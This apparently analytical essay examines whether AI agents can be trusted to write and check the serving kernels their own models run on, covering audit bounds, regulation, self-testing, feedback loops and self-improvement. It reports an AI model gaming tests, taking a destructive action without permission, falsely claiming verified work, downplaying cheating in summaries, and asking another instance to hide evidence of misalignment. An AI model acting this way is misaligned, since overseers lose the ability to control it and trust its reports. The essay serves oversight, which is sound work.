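Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, use such probabilities to bound the safety result without generating or judging new replies. They sample replies from the old stack and calculate how much more or less likely each one is under the new stack. Suppose there are 1,000 replies and the original audit found that 1 per cent were harmful. In the worst case, the ten harmful replies are the ten whose probability rose the most. If those ten became 1.8 times as likely on average, the estimated harmful rate on the new stack is at most 1.8 per cent.

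Kulynych and Asoodeh tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the standard research software as the old stack. When the new stack was vLLM, the bounds stayed fairly close to the original result, within 5 points on one benchmark, but that margin is still far too coarse for a failure rate of 1 per cent. The bounds were wide for two quantised versions, which they take as a sign that a model may need a new audit. The bounds widen as the reply gets longer, because the small differences at each token multiply, so they would suit short replies or opening tokens better than a coding agent's long sessions.

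The tests run after a kernel rewrite should therefore depend on the kind of change. If the outputs are identical bit for bit, the earlier evidence about replies still holds, and only monitors that read activations need testing. If the rewrite changes only rounding, reviewers should first compare opening-token probabilities before and after the change on a few thousand harmful and harmless prompts, some of them long, and run the full safety tests only if they find a systematic shift. If the rewrite uses a coarser number format or skips part of the computation, reviewers should run the full tests from the start.

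### What the rules require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, leaving large developers to explain in their own published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. It also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which suggests that its drafters had changes to the weights in mind. A developer could reasonably argue that new kernels don't modify the model at all, but that would be harder to argue if the change made the model answer many more harmful requests.

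The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks has been "materially undermined". Changes that can trigger an update include further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. A kernel rewrite isn't on that list, but one that makes tokens much cheaper could lead to more computing power being used, because the model could think for longer at the same price.

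The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any significant change in how an existing model is deployed that makes the earlier safety reports "no longer reasonably applicable". Its examples are offering fine-tuning access, releasing weights and adding major new features.

None of these three texts mentions kernels, so the question remains open. The EU and OpenAI wordings depend on the effect of a change rather than its kind, so they would cover a rewrite that shifted refusals far enough. But a developer that doesn't measure refusals after a rewrite will have no grounds to think that anything has shifted, so the duty to reassess the model will never arise.

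## Whether a model can be relied on to check its own kernels

OpenAI describes serving optimisation as a continuous loop in which engineers measure what happens in production, find the largest gaps, make changes, and verify that the whole system has improved. It writes that Sol and Codex "accelerate every part of that loop". If that includes verification, Sol helps to check kernels that it wrote.

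Programmers test their own code all the time, so it isn't strange for a model to check its own kernels. Self-checking fails if the model misunderstands what the kernel should do, if it is rewarded more for passing the test than for doing the work, or if nobody else can read the result.

### When the kernel and its test share a mistake

Layer normalisation, a common operation in language models, rescales a row of numbers by their spread. For the row 1, 2, 3, 4, the mean is 2.5 and the squared distances from it add up to 5. PyTorch's layer normalisation divides that sum by the count, 4, and gets a variance of 1.25. By default, PyTorch's general variance function divides by one less than the count, 3, and gets 1.67.

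Suppose an agent wrongly believes that layer normalisation computes variance the way the general variance function does. It writes a kernel that divides by 3, a reference that divides by 3, and a test that expects 1.67. The kernel passes on every input, however tight the tolerance. FpSan finds matching bits, and a proof of equivalence would also succeed, because the kernel and the reference are equivalent.

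Asking the same model again may not help. GPT‑5.6 Terra made the same NaN mistake in all five of its attempts at a softmax kernel. Suppose a kernel contains a certain mistake one time in 20. If an independent author makes the same mistake in the reference implementation one time in 20, both contain it only once in 400. If the model that wrote the kernel also writes the reference and always repeats the mistake, both contain it once in 20, and comparing them never catches it. A reviewing agent that starts from a fresh context has the same weights, so it may well make the same mistake.

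A compiler-based check such as FpSan gives a result that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but someone still has to choose the reference and the inputs. For most rewrites, the code that ran the model during training is a good reference. It defines the computation the weights were trained for, and it was written before the agent's kernel. If the agent can't edit that code, it can't introduce its own misunderstanding into the reference.

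This works well for an established operation on familiar hardware, but less well for a new operation or a new chip, where the agent's version may be the first. Even then, a person can usually write a slow reference implementation in a few lines and check it against examples worked by hand. The test inputs also need an independent author, because an agent that doesn't account for odd row lengths won't test them.

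### When passing the test pays better than doing the work

The usual optimisation loop rewards correctness only as far as the test measures it. The best public evidence on how GPT‑5.6 Sol behaves under that kind of incentive comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

METR tried to measure Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

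| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Depending on the scoring rule alone, the estimate ranges from a little over a working day to about 24 times that, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives as nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

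OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports related behaviour in coding sessions from the company's own staff, which GPT‑5.5 and Sol each continued from the same points. Sol did things that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT‑5.5, though still rarely. In one incident, a user had allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. In another, a script simply assigned the known answer to an equation, and Sol edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified the equation, although it knew it hadn't.

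That script closely resembles a kernel test exploit, and the agent also wrote the report on its own success. OpenAI partly attributes the behaviour to Sol's greater persistence. For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, however, OpenAI forecast that Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30 per cent less often than GPT‑5.5. Kernel writing is much more like the coding sessions than those conversations.

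Neither METR's results nor these incidents concern production kernels. OpenAI has a kernel test, KernelGen 1P, in which an agent writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. The agent must avoid shortcuts such as doing the computation on the host processor, faking the benchmark or fitting the code to the grader. OpenAI says Sol performs strongly on this test, but that performance may not carry over to production.

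The system card also summarises work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high target scores. In its summaries for the user, Sol often played down or omitted its cheating, though it described the same strategy as cheating in its private reasoning. In a separate test, monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning. Whoever approves a kernel therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of it. A second copy of the model is also a doubtful safeguard. METR says the incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

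Measuring serving costs in production guards against false speedups but doesn't detect wrong answers. A kernel that exploits a benchmark's timer saves no money, so if OpenAI measured its 20 per cent figure on real traffic, that kind of exploit can't explain it. But a kernel that skips part of the computation does lower the serving bill, even if its output is wrong.

METR also finds it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI caught and reported it. It worries that a later model that shows much less misbehaviour may have learned to avoid detection. Deliberate tampering would be more serious than these shortcuts, but AISI found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted.

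### When nobody can read the kernel

OpenAI advises people who use GPT‑5.6 as a coding agent to supervise its work, particularly over long tasks. This is hard to do for kernels because they can be very long. The median kernel from Amazon's agents was about 7,000 lines. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reviewer would need 35 hours to read it, and a hundred such kernels would take almost two years of full-time work. The amount of code is also growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

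Kernel code is hard to review partly because it is long and partly because some bugs are omissions. Even an expert can overlook a missing barrier between two threads.

Engineers trust compilers whose output they don't read and vendors' libraries whose source they have never seen, because both have been tested and used for years. It is reasonable to compare an agent's kernels to these, but there is less reason to trust the kernels. A compiler applies the same rules to every program, so fixing a bug in the compiler fixes it for all of them. An agent writes each kernel afresh, so its success with one is weaker evidence about the next. A kernel also can't build up years of use if the agent replaces it every few weeks.

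It is more practical for people to review the reference implementation, the contract and the list of test inputs than the long kernel itself. Together these might run to a few hundred lines, and tools can then check the kernel against them. This also focuses human review on the place where a mistake shared by the kernel and its checks would enter.

### When a fault feeds back into the model

engineering87 (2026), in *When AI Builds Itself*, a post on a personal blog, argues that speed is the boring risk of self-improvement and that the interesting one is the loop's role as a channel for error. With kernels the channel is easy to trace, because the model that runs on a faulty kernel may write and check the next one.

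A severe kernel fault soon stops the model's work, because a model that produces garbled text can't write code that compiles. Faults that are mild or appear only under certain conditions are more worrying. Coding agents are especially exposed to errors that grow with prompt length, like the one in Z.ai's KDA merges, because their sessions are long. Many tests use short prompts, so an agent could be running on a degraded model that scores normally on a benchmark.

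A fault can persist even if it doesn't make the model worse at writing kernels, because a test that compares each new kernel with the previous one will reject a kernel that corrects the fault.

The number of faulty kernels can level off even when each one causes the model to write more. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts in each round, 200 of them faulty, and the tests let through one faulty kernel in 100, so two reach production. Suppose also that each of these degrades the model enough to cause ten more faulty attempts in the next round, when the agent replaces all the kernels. The model then writes 220 faulty kernels, and 2.2 get through on average. The average rises to 2.22 in the following round and stays at about that level.

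How fast escaped faults build up depends on the number of extra faulty attempts each one causes, multiplied by the share that the tests miss. Here that is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so each escaped fault leads to an average of 0.1 more. If the agent also writes the tests, and they miss one faulty kernel in ten, the product is 10 × 0.1 = 1. The average number of escaped faults is then 20, 40 and 60 in successive rounds, and it keeps rising. The numbers are invented, but they show that weak tests let more faults through at the start and also increase the number that each escaped fault leads to.

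No public report describes a model whose faulty kernels made it worse at writing the next ones, and for small faults this seems unlikely. A coding agent runs its code, sees the errors and tries again, so a slightly worse model often just takes longer. A fault that persists unnoticed is much more plausible than one that grows.

The damage is also reversible unless the model takes part in training. A faulty kernel doesn't change the weights, so putting the old kernel back restores the model completely. But The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained Luna, the smallest GPT‑5.6 model, from a fairly vague prompt. If a serving fault corrupts the data or the decisions in such a run, the effects can end up in another model's weights, and replacing the kernel won't remove them.

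Several measures break the loop. A reference that the agent can't edit keeps the definition of a correct result constant while the kernels change. An older, trusted serving build can run the agent whenever it writes or reviews kernels, so that faults in the new kernels can't affect the model that judges them. At OpenAI's figures, this would cost about 25 per cent more per token, but only for tokens used in kernel work. The older build may have its own faults, but not ones that the latest rewrite introduced. A person who approves each release can also break the loop, if they see test results from outside it and not only the agent's summary.

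### Whether cheaper serving amounts to self-improvement

A feedback loop can pass on improvements as well as faults. In July 2026, two contributors to Cunningham and colleagues' paper listed the competing definitions of recursive self-improvement in a note for METR (2026). Some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, which arguably includes Sol's kernel work. Others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous, and Sol's work is far from either.

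OpenAI's 20 per cent saving gives 1.25 times the output for the same money, but the gain comes only once. Anthropic's standard is a sustained twofold speed-up, meaning that AI development keeps moving at twice its former pace. Cheaper tokens let a company run more agents, but they don't make research go 1.25 times as fast, because research also needs people and experiments. Further savings soon become difficult. Cunningham and colleagues use kernels as an example of limited room for improvement, since a kernel that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can improve by a factor of two at most. Three cuts of 20 per cent would nearly reach that limit (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

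Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control of AI systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks self-improvement for a similar reason. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

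OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it assessed the cyber capabilities of its next model, Astra. OpenAI rates Sol below High for self-improvement. Sol did well on kernels, but it solved only some of the research bugs that had taken OpenAI's staff hours or days, and it often fell back on a few narrow strategies when it had to improve another model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says models below High aren't worrying in this category. That may be right about the pace of research, but it has no bearing on whether a kernel is correct, which a model far below High can still get wrong.

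OpenAI also has an internal RSI Index, which combines tasks such as debugging research systems, optimising kernels, running experiments and improving another model. According to The Decoder, Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT‑5.5. The index is an aggregate, so the gain doesn't show how much better Sol has become at kernels, and it measures ability on set tasks, not any actual speed-up at OpenAI. (The Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index* is a separate, outside benchmark.)

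Whether such gains can sustain themselves depends on how much of each one survives a trip round the loop. Cunningham and colleagues break this down into three numbers. They estimate that 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The last number, r, is the proportional increase in research effort for each extra point. The loop sustains itself if

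1 × 6.5 × r > 1,

so r has to exceed about 0.15, or 15 per cent per point.

The estimate of r comes from Claude Opus 4.8's 16-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. The product is then 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.59. An initial gain of 1 per cent therefore leads to another 0.59 per cent, then 0.34, and so on, with the feedback dying out as the total approaches 2.4 per cent.

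These figures could be too high or too low. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own assessment, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the return seems to have been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In this model, cheaper serving matters mainly because the same money buys more AI labour for research. The effect depends on what share of research spending goes on running models, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that. If the share were a tenth, 25 per cent more AI labour would raise research effort by about 2 per cent (1.25^0.1 ≈ 1.02). But the share may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

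*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model with a reproduction number, which is above 1 when improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. Higher baseline productivity can speed up progress without changing that number. A one-off saving on kernels looks like this kind of gain, which is useful but isn't evidence of self-sustaining improvement.

### What an outside reviewer would need to see

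A reviewer who wanted to know whether Sol's kernels are sound would need four kinds of record.

| Record | What it would settle | What developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| Change log: each kernel replaced, the date, the model that wrote it and the build it ran on | Which kernels a fault or a safety test involved | OpenAI gives total savings; Z.ai describes a few changes; HeyGen and the University of Washington released their code |
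| Rejected kernels, with reasons | How many faulty ones probably got through | NVIDIA reports 589 rejected submissions for its benchmark; OpenAI gives no count |
| Test coverage: the reference and its author, shapes, number formats, inputs and sanitizers | Whether a shared mistake could pass | OpenAI names FpSan; the VibeServe paper states its numerical gate |
| Sign-off: who approved each release and what they read | Whether anyone outside the loop checked it | OpenAI doesn't say; Z.ai says people review high-risk changes |

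Developers seldom publish the rejected kernels, though these would be among the most useful records, because outsiders cannot estimate even roughly how many faulty kernels passed the tests without knowing how many were rejected. Suppose a reviewer plants 100 known faults and the tests catch 95. If the same tests rejected 380 of the agent's kernels for real faults, the agent probably wrote about 380/0.95 = 400 faulty ones, and about 20 passed. This estimate assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

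A clean test result for a kernel means little without test coverage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in alignment tests, where the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

METR's evaluation of Sol indicates how much access outsiders currently get. OpenAI let METR use the model, read its raw reasoning and see answers to a risk questionnaire, but the list of what OpenAI provided includes no serving code or kernel tests. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

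Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could share, such as research spending by type and the share of technical advances that AI produced. These data would help show how fast AI is speeding up its own development, but not whether the code is correct. Kernels are trade secrets, so a developer has good reason to keep the source private. It could still publish the number of kernels replaced and rejected, the shapes and formats tested, where the references came from, and whether a person approved each release.
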